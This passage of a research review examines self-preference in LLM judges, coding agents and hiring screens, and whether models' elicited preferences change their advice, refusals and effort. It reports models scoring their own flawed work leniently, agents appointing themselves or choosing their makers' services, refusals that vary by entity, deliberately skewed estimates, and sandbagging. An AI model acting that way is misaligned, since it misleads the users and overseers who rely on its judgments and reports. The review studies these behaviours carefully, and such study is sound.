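Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Of the earlier cases, 51% remained statistically significant. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge voted on other models' answers, leaving 10.4%. That 10.4% averages judges that favour themselves with judges that do the opposite, so it understates the bias of the first group. Several of the larger Qwen models still showed clear excess self-preference on more than one task.

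The GPT-4 result is a problem for the self-recognition account, which began with GPT-4 and these news summaries. With the control, GPT-4 was *less* likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. The sample was small, with 104 XSUM summaries and 59 from CNN/DailyMail, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior. Still, the original evidence does not establish that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries because it had written them.

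The control may be incomplete, since two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar, though less precise. When both answers share a mistake, a false belief about the correct answer should affect the judge's votes on them equally, so the remaining excess probably has another source. It could be the judge's style, the low perplexity of its own wording, or its recognition of its own text.

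Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with quality differently, by looking for equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They compared how often a judge picked its own answer from these pairs with a baseline built from other models' answers. More capable judges were often no less biased, and some were more biased. The matching was imperfect, but it agreed with human experts on 79.8% of pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart.

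Yang and colleagues use the term "Machiavellian" for judges that can tell good answers from bad ones but still favour their own. Their experiment measured how often a judge picked its own answer from a matched pair. A high rate could have many causes, and the experiment did not test for the scheming that the name suggests.

### Self-preference among equally familiar texts

If familiarity explained all self-preference, a judge would treat its own text like any other text of the same perplexity. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) checked this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it avoids commas or, if it is a program, whether it passes a certain test. On two of their three benchmarks, software can determine the correct answers.

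The measure uses only the criteria that a text fails. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own text by the average rate at which it wrongly passes texts from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 as a judge marked 128 of these (38%) as passed. Its average rate for programs from unrelated models was 1.9%, so the ratio was about 20.

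Strong programmers make subtle mistakes that any judge might miss, so the researchers compared GPT-5 with individual models of similar ability, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures as the other model's. This rules out a simple difference in test difficulty, but GPT-5 could still have missed its own bugs for the same reason it wrote them, because two programs can fail the same test through different bugs.

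For the perplexity analysis, they sorted all the texts into four groups by familiarity to each judge. Most of a judge's own texts fell into the most familiar group, so the ratios for the other groups are unreliable. They also asked each judge whether it had written each text, and calculated separate ratios for the judge's own texts that it recognised and those it didn't. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

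| Benchmark | Most familiar quarter of texts | Own texts the judge recognised | Own texts it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

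On LiveCodeBench, self-preference persisted among familiar texts, which is evidence against perplexity as the full explanation. This evidence is not decisive, because the group includes a quarter of all texts and a judge's own programs may still be the most familiar ones in it. On IFEval, no self-preference remained in this group. On HealthBench, the ratio was barely above 1, but these judges had shown little self-preference there to begin with, so there was little for perplexity to explain.

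Recognition was associated with a large difference on LiveCodeBench, a smaller one on HealthBench, and no clear difference on IFEval. But a judge might be more inclined to claim a program that looks correct to it, and also more likely to pass that program by mistake if it fails. Its answers to "did you write this?" and "does this pass?" would then be related even if neither influenced the other. Length may also be a factor. Across all twelve judges in the study, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter.

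The perplexity and recognition analyses covered nine models with publicly available weights, so they left out GPT-5, the judge with the largest bias. The earlier work also left its most biased judge, GPT-4, out of its test of what causes the bias. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with those of unrelated models, with a ratio of 0.71. This would not be expected if language models had a general drive to promote their own writing.

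### How likelihood can leak into a verdict

If familiarity causes part of the remaining bias, it could do so through the way the judge reaches a verdict, without the judge having any goal.

The judge model produces its verdict token after reading both texts, so it can use what it computed while reading them, which probably includes how surprising each text was. Training rewards the model for using any clue that helps predict the next token, and surprise helps predict reviews. Garbled writing is surprising, and readers tend to criticise it more than fluent writing, so the model should predict a bad review after reading a garbled essay. This becomes a bias when an essay is surprising only because it is original.

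We can write this as a simple model of the judge. Let Q be the judge's estimate of how much better essay A is than essay B, and let w and v be the weights it gives to quality and familiarity:

ln( p(A) / p(B) ) = w × Q + v × ( ln perplexity of B − ln perplexity of A )

Suppose the essays are equally good, so Q is 0. If A has a perplexity of 4, B has a perplexity of 8, and v is 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42, and the judge gives A a probability of 60%. If the judge wrote A, this will look like self-preference, but the formula has no term for authorship or for what happens after the verdict.

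Giving some weight to familiarity can make a judge more accurate. Fluency is some evidence of an essay's quality, so a judge that uses evidence well should rely on it more when quality is hard to assess. This would make the bias worst on questions the judge can't answer itself, where much of the measured self-preference occurs. It also fits a result from Yang and colleagues, who reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity. Judges probably rely less on a general impression of fluency when the question is specific.

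Reasoning before the verdict should help for the same reason, but the evidence conflicts. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning first substantially reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found inconsistent effects, and self-preference often increased in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason on IFEval and saw no reduction in the bias. Either extra reasoning doesn't always improve the estimate of quality, or fluency is not the main source of the bias in these models.

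A correlation between perplexity and verdict can also arise when v is zero. On a factual question, the probability a model gives to an answer partly reflects what it has learned about the facts. A model that has learned that 7 × 8 = 54 will give "54" low perplexity and also judge it correct. The same learned error produces both results, so the low perplexity doesn't cause the verdict. An experimenter could test whether wording itself affects the verdict by rewording an answer to change its perplexity but not its content, then checking whether the verdict changes.

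Labels could work in a similar way. A model's training data contains many opinions about named AI systems, and post-training may have taught the model to describe itself as capable and careful. It could therefore treat a label attributing an essay to itself as evidence of quality, even when the same essay can have either label. This would explain why a label can change the score of an identical text. It might also explain why the effect varies so much between studies, since models differ in what they have learned about themselves and their competitors.

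### What would make the bias a want

A judge might want to read familiar text, or it might want its own text to win. Self-preference is poor evidence that it wants to read familiar text, because the judge has already read both essays when it gives its verdict, and choosing the familiar one does not give it any more text like it to read.

The second want is a better fit, because a verdict can decide which text wins. But the experiments did not vary what winning would lead to. To test this, the experimenter could tell the judge that a program will delete the higher-scoring essay and publish the other. The question about quality stays the same, so a judge that merely overrates its own essay should still give it the higher score. A judge that wants its essay published would have a reason to score it lower. If the judge lowered its essay's score under this rule and raised it again under the usual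 one, its verdicts would depend on their outcome. The test would not show whether the judge would give anything up to get its essay published.

Without evidence of this kind, laboratory self-preference supports only the weakest of the four claims, that the judge's scores are biased. Some judges, including several Qwen models, still clearly show this bias after the corrections. For many others, the self-preference reported in earlier studies mostly reflected good answers or shared mistakes.

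A biased judge can influence future text even if it has no preference about that text. Developers often use judges to select or score training examples for new models. If the judge in the example above chooses between many pairs of equally good essays, each with the same difference in perplexity, it will pick the more familiar essay about 60% of the time. The next model will then train on more text in that style. Panickssery and colleagues warn that training a model on its own feedback could amplify the bias.

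## Self-favouring choices in hiring screens and coding agents

Employers use language models to screen job applicants, and a model may have to choose between an application it wrote and one written by someone else. Its choice can affect who gets an interview. Programmers use language models to write software, including software that itself calls a language model, and the model writing the code may have to choose between its maker's products and another company's. That choice can affect which company gains a customer.

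### Résumés rewritten and judged by the same model

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before chatbots were in wide use. The researchers removed the short summary of the candidate from each résumé, gave a model the rest, and had it write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They then gave the same model the old and new summaries in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and had it answer "A" or "B" to the question of which candidate was stronger, although both summaries described the same person.

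The larger models had a self-preference of roughly 67% to 82%, after statistical adjustment for features of the writing such as its length, its tone and its overlap with the rest of the résumé. Each figure is the probability that the model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. GPT-4o's 82% means that, with those features equal, it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Smaller models were less biased, with 28% for Mistral 7B, 12% for Llama 3.2 3B and no clear bias for Llama 3.2 1B.

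The adjustment may miss some of what makes one summary more useful than another. In one example, the candidate's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4o's lists a degree, two languages and four past jobs, so a judge that sees only the summaries learns more from GPT-4o's. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with models that polished the human summary without adding or removing information. Their regression results imply that GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to about 49%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to about 69%. Extra information may explain part of the original effect, but a large bias remained.

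Most of this bias seems to be a preference for model-written prose over human prose. When the judges compared their own summaries with another model's, only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured itself, by 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B after adjustment. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. An applicant might therefore get much of the advantage by using any capable model, even if the employer uses a different one.

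The models in this study are now old, and newer ones vary in how much they favour themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four LLM judges scored conversations about customer complaints. All four favoured their own model family, but GPT-5's bias was much weaker than that of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B.

Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring by simulating a screen with five candidates, each entered twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the screening model's. The model had to pick four of the ten entries for interview. An unbiased screen would pick two of each kind on average. Across 24 occupations, entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Entering each candidate twice keeps qualifications equal, but real applicant pools don't look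 like this, so the size of the effect in practice will depend on how many applicants use a model and how they use it.

### What an instruction or a vote removes

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they told the judge not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumé, and to focus only on the quality of the content. Second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B.

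| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference with no remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| With the instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| With the vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

One added instruction removed more than half of the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, which probably wouldn't happen if the model had a robust goal of getting its own text through the screen. This is only moderate evidence against such a goal, because a goal could still give way to instructions. The 61% that remained for GPT-4o isn't good evidence for a goal either. A judge that simply takes fluent prose as a sign of a strong candidate may never consider who wrote it, so telling it to ignore the author would change little.

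Xu and colleagues interpret the reduction as a sign that the instruction disrupts self-recognition. But they rely on earlier studies to argue that self-recognition is the cause. The instruction also told the judge to focus on quality, so either part of it could have produced the reduction.

The vote provides even less evidence about goals, because it leaves the large model's own verdict unchanged. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own summary 91% of the time and two coin flips replace the small models. GPT-4o's choice loses only when both coins go against it, which happens a quarter of the time. Its own summary then wins 0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 70.5% of the votes, and the bias falls from 82% to 41%. The real vote reduced the bias somewhat more, but much of the improvement may come from diluting one biased vote with two nearly random ones. That would also make the screen worse at finding good candidates.

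### Three tests of coding agents

*The Quiet Bundling* (2026), a report on the Free Systems blog, began with an observation its authors made in a class. When they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a program in which five companies' models discuss a question and a chairman sums up, the agent always made Claude the chairman.

The researchers then tested two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's Codex, on about 3,600 decisions. Both ran inside a command-line *wrapper*, a program that connects the model to files and tools and gives it standing instructions (a system prompt).

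The first test looked for biased scores. Each agent graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality. The researchers attributed the code at random to Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or named no author. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code with its own maker's label. Claude graded code labelled as Claude's and as Codex's about equally, and both agents gave slightly higher marks to code labelled as human.

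The second test gave the agents 25 unfinished programs that needed an AI model for a feature such as summarising text. None of the programs used any company's programming interface, the library for calling its models, so the agent had to pick one. When the prompt listed no options, Claude picked Anthropic's interface more than 80% of the time, and Codex picked OpenAI's almost every time. Another version of the prompt described the rival's interface as faster and better documented, with invented benchmark figures. Codex then mostly switched to the rival, but Claude still picked Anthropic's interface in 88% of runs.

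In the third test, the agents designed systems for judging important matters, such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract. Half of the 30 scenarios required one model in a position of authority, and the other half required an evaluator for each of four models' outputs. When the prompt named no candidates, both agents nearly always appointed their own model. Codex chose other models more often when the prompt listed candidates or recommended one. Claude appointed itself 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor.

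A researcher who ran only the grading test would have concluded that these agents were fair to their competitors. By contrast, the résumé judges gave heavily biased verdicts, but nobody tested what they would choose.

Other evidence on the agents' scores is mixed. Anthropic has also tested whether its models favour transcripts labelled as Claude's. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the bias was under 0.2 points out of ten for Opus 4.6 and more noticeable for the older Haiku 4.5. But *Value leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found biased scores in a similar setting. In that study, coding agents received a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code scored answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" above answers labelled "GPT-4o". All the agents also gave higher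 scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models, so they were probably treating the label partly as evidence of quality. A specific model's name gives an agent more information about likely quality than the word "Claude" alone.

### The same model without its wrapper

Claude's persistence looks like a strong preference for Anthropic. *The Quiet Bundling* tested where it came from by running the same tasks on the same model through Anthropic's API, without the Claude Code wrapper.

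| Decision by Claude Opus 4.6 | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks Anthropic's interface | more than 80% | 22% |
| Picks Anthropic's interface when the prompt praises OpenAI's | 88% | 16% |
| Appoints itself judge when the prompt recommends a competitor | 92% | 7% |

Without the wrapper, Opus 4.6 picked OpenAI's interface on most runs, which is some evidence against it having a standing aim of promoting Anthropic.

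The model's written reasoning suggests that one part of the wrapper, a "skill" named claude-api, influenced its choice. A skill is a package of instructions and reference material that an agent can open for relevant tasks. In a run where the prompt praised OpenAI's interface, the model wrote that the benchmarks seemed designed to push it toward OpenAI. It then wrote that it was Claude, cited the claude-api skill, and chose Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, claude-api is for building software with Anthropic's interface and does not activate for general programming or for code that uses another company's interface. Those rules give no reason for the skill to activate in programs that did not yet use any AI company's interface.

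But a skill can influence a model without activating. According to Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude*, the system prompt always includes a short description of each skill, which the model uses to determine when to open the skill. Opus 4.6 therefore probably had a sentence about building with Anthropic's interface in its system prompt when it chose. *The Quiet Bundling* describes this sentence as an activation rule that the model treated as an instruction to prefer Anthropic.

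This explanation is plausible but not established. Removing the wrapper also removed the rest of the system prompt, so the comparison can't isolate the skill's effect. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always accurately describe what caused its choice, and in the appointment test the model didn't mention the skill. The source of Codex's choices is less clear because the report gives no comparable result for Codex without its wrapper.

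Codex's choices changed when the prompt described a better outcome from the rival's interface, while Claude's hardly did. An agent that wanted the best software should have switched if it believed the benchmarks. An agent would have had no reason to switch if it wanted Anthropic to gain a customer, or if it was following what it took to be a standing instruction. The standing-instruction explanation best fits the drop to 16% without the wrapper.

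### The identity a model is told it has

The wrapper may also have mattered because it told the model it was Claude. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, studied the effect of such information in 72 experiments on eight models. In their main task, a model sees 16 words, such as "joy", "smart", "war" and "failure", and assigns one of two names to each. In a typical answer, GPT-4o gave "GPT" to all the pleasant words and "Gemini" to all the unpleasant ones.

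The researchers first found this favouritism in the models' public chat websites but could not reproduce it when they called the models directly, without a system prompt. Called this way, the models could not identify themselves. When the researchers added a line with the model's name, the favouritism returned, and it matched the name even when the name was false. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, 98% of its word choices favoured OpenAI over Google, compared with only 10% when they told it that it was the competing model. Models told that they were Kingo, a fictional model, favoured Ramp AI, its fictional maker.

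Factors other than the model's assigned identity also influenced its choices. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman in about 95% of its choices, no matter which model it was told it was. Lehr and colleagues suggest that fame contributed to this.

Assigned identity also changed ratings in realistic tasks, though by less than the word tests might suggest. GPT-4o rated two similar job candidates on a seven-point scale, one of whom praised ChatGPT and the other Gemini. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised ChatGPT 5.17 and the other 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. Across all such tasks, a randomly chosen rating of the option that matched the assigned identity was higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option 65.6% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral lowered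 this only to 64.9%. An instruction had much more effect on the résumé judges, but it named the specific thing to ignore.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models associate "self" with "good", and that a name determines what counts as self. They also found the association without an assigned name, when the task used words such as "me" and "them". They state that they do not infer sentience or agency from it.

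These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed aim of benefiting OpenAI or the network that OpenAI trained. They fit better with a preference that belongs to the persona the model is playing. The experiments don't rule out a system that aims to promote whatever it believes itself to be, because such a system would also favour a different side when its name changed. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to associate speaking as someone with speaking well of them.

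### Choices that favour the maker without its wrapper

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether coding agents favour their makers only because of a prompt, as the Claude Code result might suggest, though it did not include Anthropic's models. The agents worked on 20 kinds of programming task that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation. They ran in OpenCode, a wrapper that belongs to none of the companies whose services were on offer.

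Some services are popular with every model, so a raw count of choices would be misleading. In a messaging task, all the models except Amazon's chose Google's service, and Amazon's chose Amazon's. The researchers therefore took the rate at which a model picked its own company and subtracted the rate at which three unaffiliated models picked that company. If a Google model picks Google 60% of the time and the unaffiliated models do so 45% of the time, the bias is 15 percentage points.

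When models wrote code in a single reply, six of the ten affiliated models had a clear bias toward their maker or its close partner, up to 18.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they worked as agents and wrote ten files in sequence, all seven affiliated models tested had a positive bias, which reached 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Amazon's Nova Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured Google less than the unaffiliated models did in single replies, but as an agent it favoured Google 16.3 points more than they did.

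A maker's wrapper can produce biased choices, but some models make them without one. Training data is a plausible cause, since a company may train its models on more examples of its own services. Catal and colleagues did not test causes and warn against treating their results as evidence of intent. Listing the alternatives in the prompt reduced Nova Pro's bias as an agent from 51.0 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

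Models also differ in how often they delegate work to models from their own company. In *DecisionBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so at 3.65 times the rate expected by chance, based on only 52 delegations. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own company's models at 0.70 times the chance rate. The comparison with chance doesn't account for which models were best at the tasks, so some of these choices may have been sensible.

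### Familiar inputs without steering

An agent that writes ten files reads its earlier work as it goes, so its choice of service in the first file becomes part of its later input. Catal and colleagues tested whether that choice carried over to later files that did unrelated jobs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90.3% of the services in those later files were Google's. Gemini would often have chosen Google anyway, so the result for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is more informative. Qwen began with an Alibaba service in only 4.5% of runs, but in those runs 77.8% of the services in the later files were Alibaba's. There were only about nine such runs, and some may have involved tasks where Alibaba's services were unusually attractive.

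Ordinary prediction could produce this consistency. A project that uses one company's service in its first file is likely to use that company's services elsewhere, so a model that continues the project in the usual way will do the same. The agent's actions make its own inputs more uniform, but it need not have chosen the first service in order to make the later files easier to predict.

Something similar could happen to a hiring screen over a longer period. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which applicants adopt the style that gets them shortlisted. This is a forecast, because their simulation used fixed résumés. If it happened, the odds that an applicant uses the screening model would grow as the odds did in the earlier example of reposted stories. Suppose that 20% of applicants use the model to write their résumés, that doing so makes them 40% more likely to be shortlisted,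 and that each new round of applicants uses it at the same rate as those shortlisted in the previous round. After five rounds, about 57% of applicants would use it, and the screen would receive much more text that is familiar to it.

The screen could apply the same rule to every résumé without any information about how applicants respond. If applicants began to avoid the favoured style, perhaps because human interviewers disliked it, the screen would receive less familiar résumés but still apply the same rule. A screen that was trying to receive familiar résumés would have a reason to change its verdicts once it learned that its verdicts were driving such résumés away.

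## Whether preference rankings change advice, refusals and effort

Researchers can look for preferences in a model by asking it to choose between two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving one cockroach, and repeating this for thousands of pairs. This method is called *utility elicitation*. The model's answers usually fit a consistent ranking.

The studies that measure how often preferences found by asking a model show up in its behaviour concern donations, countries, animals and policies, not familiar text. Their results still affect how much we should conclude if a model reports that it prefers familiar text.

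### Advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on 72 entities that could receive a donation. The entities were all of one type, which the paper does not disclose. For every pair, each model named the entity with the more positive impact on the world, and the researchers built a ranking from these choices. Each model also ordered 36 of the entities in a single list. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of .91 to .92, where 1 would mean the same order.

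A ranking can be consistent without expressing a preference. As a control, the researchers had the models order the same 36 entities alphabetically. The two methods then produced rankings that correlated above .99, but this isn't evidence that the models prefer names that come earlier in the alphabet.

Next, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities should get the money. If a model refused, the researchers asked again, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. In a separate test, the user asked a yes-or-no question about a short passage and promised to donate $1,000 to a named entity if the model answered correctly. The table shows how each result correlates with the model's own ranking. A positive figure in the refusal column means the model refused more often for low-ranked entities.

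| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to give advice | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .94 | .57 | .15 (not significant) |
| B | .96 | .76 | .55 |
| C | .98 | .83 | .64 |
| D | .98 | .66 | −.24 |
| E | .98 | .81 | −.10 (not significant) |

The advice figures are weaker evidence of preferences than they appear, because "Which of these does the most good?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A model that answers both consistently will score close to 1, even if it only has a belief about which entity does more good and no preference about which one gets the money.

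The refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to treat entities differently. Model B cited neutrality in 92% of its refusals, yet it refused more often for entities it ranked low. This may be due to controversy rather than a wish to keep money from those entities, since a controversial entity might both get a low ranking and trigger a cautious reply.

In the reading test, two models were more accurate when a high-ranked entity stood to gain, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. A second set of questions gave the same pattern. But the differences were tiny. Model C's accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. Model D also refused these reading questions more often for entities it ranked high, the opposite of what it did when giving advice. This would be strange if the model generally aimed to help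 the entities it favoured.

Slama and colleagues found no effect in any model on longer tasks, including hacking puzzles that required software tools. They compared only the five highest- and five lowest-ranked entities, and they say the test could have missed a small effect. It therefore doesn't show that preferences matter less in agentic work than in reading questions. The study has since appeared in a journal. In a revised abstract, the researchers report the same findings but add that they did not directly measure *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance.

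### A preferred outcome as the prize for good work

Another weakness of reading questions as a test of motivation is that trying harder may not help. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) instead used writing tasks, which a model can nearly always do a bit better. They first elicited rankings from seven models over four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies.

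They turned the answers into numbers with a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome as having an average utility u and some random variation σ. In its standard form, the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is

P(i over j) = Φ( (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap in utility equals the combined variation in the denominator, the model picks i about 84% of the time. If the gap is twice as large, it picks i about 98% of the time. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had set aside for checking.

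Some of the rankings look like ones no developer would have intended. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, the models valued people from sub-Saharan African countries well above people from Western European ones. If such rankings guided behaviour, a model might do worse work for some people than for others.

The researchers told each model that it was entering a competition. In one prompt, the task was an essay arguing that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. If the essay won, a sponsor would fund a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. A matching prompt changed only the outcome, replacing one from the top third of that model's ranking with one from the bottom third. The other tasks were grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three judge models then compared the two pieces of writing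 without seeing the prize.

Only the value of the outcome changes, as in the experiments that lower the value of a rat's food. If the ranking measures what a model will work for, the model should write better when offered a prize it ranks higher.

The high-ranked prize didn't lead to better writing. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the writing with the high-ranked prize in 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. The judges also declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, so the difference across all pairs was even smaller.

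### Why the failure is informative

This result might only mean that the models already write as well as they can, or that the judges can't tell good writing from slightly better writing. Zhou and Ackerman tested these possibilities by changing other parts of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won, excluding ties | Combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize instead of low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
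| Added request for maximum effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful prize instead of no prize | 40.5% | Quality fell overall |

The results of asking for more effort rule out both explanations. Models told to try harder wrote longer texts with more varied vocabulary, and the judges preferred those texts. Asking raised the win rate 26.8 points above chance, while the upper end of the confidence interval for the preferred prize is 3.6 points above chance. Any effect of a preferred prize is therefore probably less than about a seventh as large as the effect of asking.

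*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an early failure that shows why this control matters. The researchers first tried a strongly worded request for effort on standard tests of science, maths and programming, and scores didn't improve. If a preferred prize had also failed to raise those scores, the reason could have been that no incentive would. Slama and colleagues' reading and agentic tasks may have had the same problem, since their study had no comparable check that extra effort would raise scores.

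The harmful prizes show that the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor, at least when the prize was alarming. When the sponsor offered to fund something like bioweapons research, the models wrote worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. A commenter on the post suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that the harmful prizes still had an effect in the same competition, and that the models' written reasoning seldom expressed suspicion.

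Further checks mostly supported this result. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. High-ranked prizes did no better than the ordinary prompt, so the low-ranked prizes weren't improving the essays too. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce larger gaps in quality, although in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, the high-ranked prize had a win rate of 57.3%. The post traces this exception to policies, since the models seem to have written worse for those they ranked very low.

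None of these checks included an attractive prize that made the models write better. Models can write better when told to, and a harmful prize can make them write worse. But these models may not treat any attractive prize as a reason to write better, whatever they think of it. The result would then show how models respond to prizes, but little about whether the rankings are preferences.

The drop in quality for harmful prizes might not be a response to outcomes either. A model could write worse because it predicts that winning would lead to bioweapons, or because alarming words in the prompt make its replies shorter and more guarded. To distinguish these explanations, the prompt could say that the sponsor will fund the weapons unless the essay wins. A model acting to prevent the weapons should then write better, while one reacting only to the words should still write worse.

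### Evidence that outcomes do affect effort

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Zhou and Ackerman. Five models rated their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100, then did the tasks in separate conversations. Their ratings correlated positively with their apparent effort, as scored by a judge model. The average correlation ranged from .31 to .44, depending on how the models were asked about motivation.

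But the task changed along with the rating. The models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting from one to a billion, which a model would do badly however motivated it was, so the rating may partly predict how well the model will do. Nahum and colleagues also added motivating or discouraging sentences to the same task. Telling a model that there was no point in trying hard reduced its effort, which is close to obeying an instruction. Promising it $1,000 raised its reported motivation, but neither that promise nor the other encouraging sentences consistently improved its work.

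*Value leakage* reports a better counterexample in an appendix. The researchers gave models a bitcoin wallet, told them to send a small sum to a named recipient, made every attempt fail, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. Models tried more often for recipients they had separately said they liked, with a correlation of .62 for Claude Opus 4.8, .50 for GPT-5.5 and .42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The task and its difficulty were the same for every recipient, so ability can't explain the difference.

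The experiment was exploratory and covered fewer than 20 recipients, so the weakest of the three correlations could be chance. Caution could also explain the correlations. GPT-5.5 refused every time to send money to the Democratic National Committee, and a milder form of the same reluctance might make a model stop early and check with the user. The analysis excludes refusals, but it can't exclude half-hearted attempts caused by that reluctance. Even so, this is the clearest sign so far that a stated preference can affect how long a model works on a task.

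*Value leakage* also reports an experiment that comes close to the reversal test. A user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and says that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when no donation is at stake, so the estimates of a model unaffected by the donation would send it to the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent it there about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

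The estimates moved up or down depending on which direction helped the good cause, so a general habit of guessing high can't explain the shifts. The shifts also made the estimates less accurate, even though the user had asked for accuracy. It is less clear whose preference this was, since the user presumably wanted the good cause to win too. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, Claude models still leaned toward letting the user choose, though less strongly, so some of the effect may be an attempt to please the user.

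### Preferences that disappear in games

If rankings affect choices but not effort, they should at least predict choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, using three open models from the Gemma, Muse and Qwen families. They gave the models 15 sets of questions, most of them adapted from behavioural economics, about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. The models then played three games in which self-interest, the other player's interest and the environment could conflict.

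The researchers described preferences in both settings with one formula:

U = (1/10) × { m × [ (1 − a) × X + a × Y ] − q × |X − Y| + e × E }

X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the environmental result. The weights m, q and e give the importance of money, equality and the environment. The weight a measures altruism, and is 0 if only the model's own earnings count and 0.5 if both players' earnings count equally.

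Suppose that in a game, each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner. The player takes a net loss of 0.6 tokens by contributing. If we ignore equality and the environment, a player with an altruism of 0.5 should contribute, because 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 is positive. A player with an altruism of 0 should keep the token.

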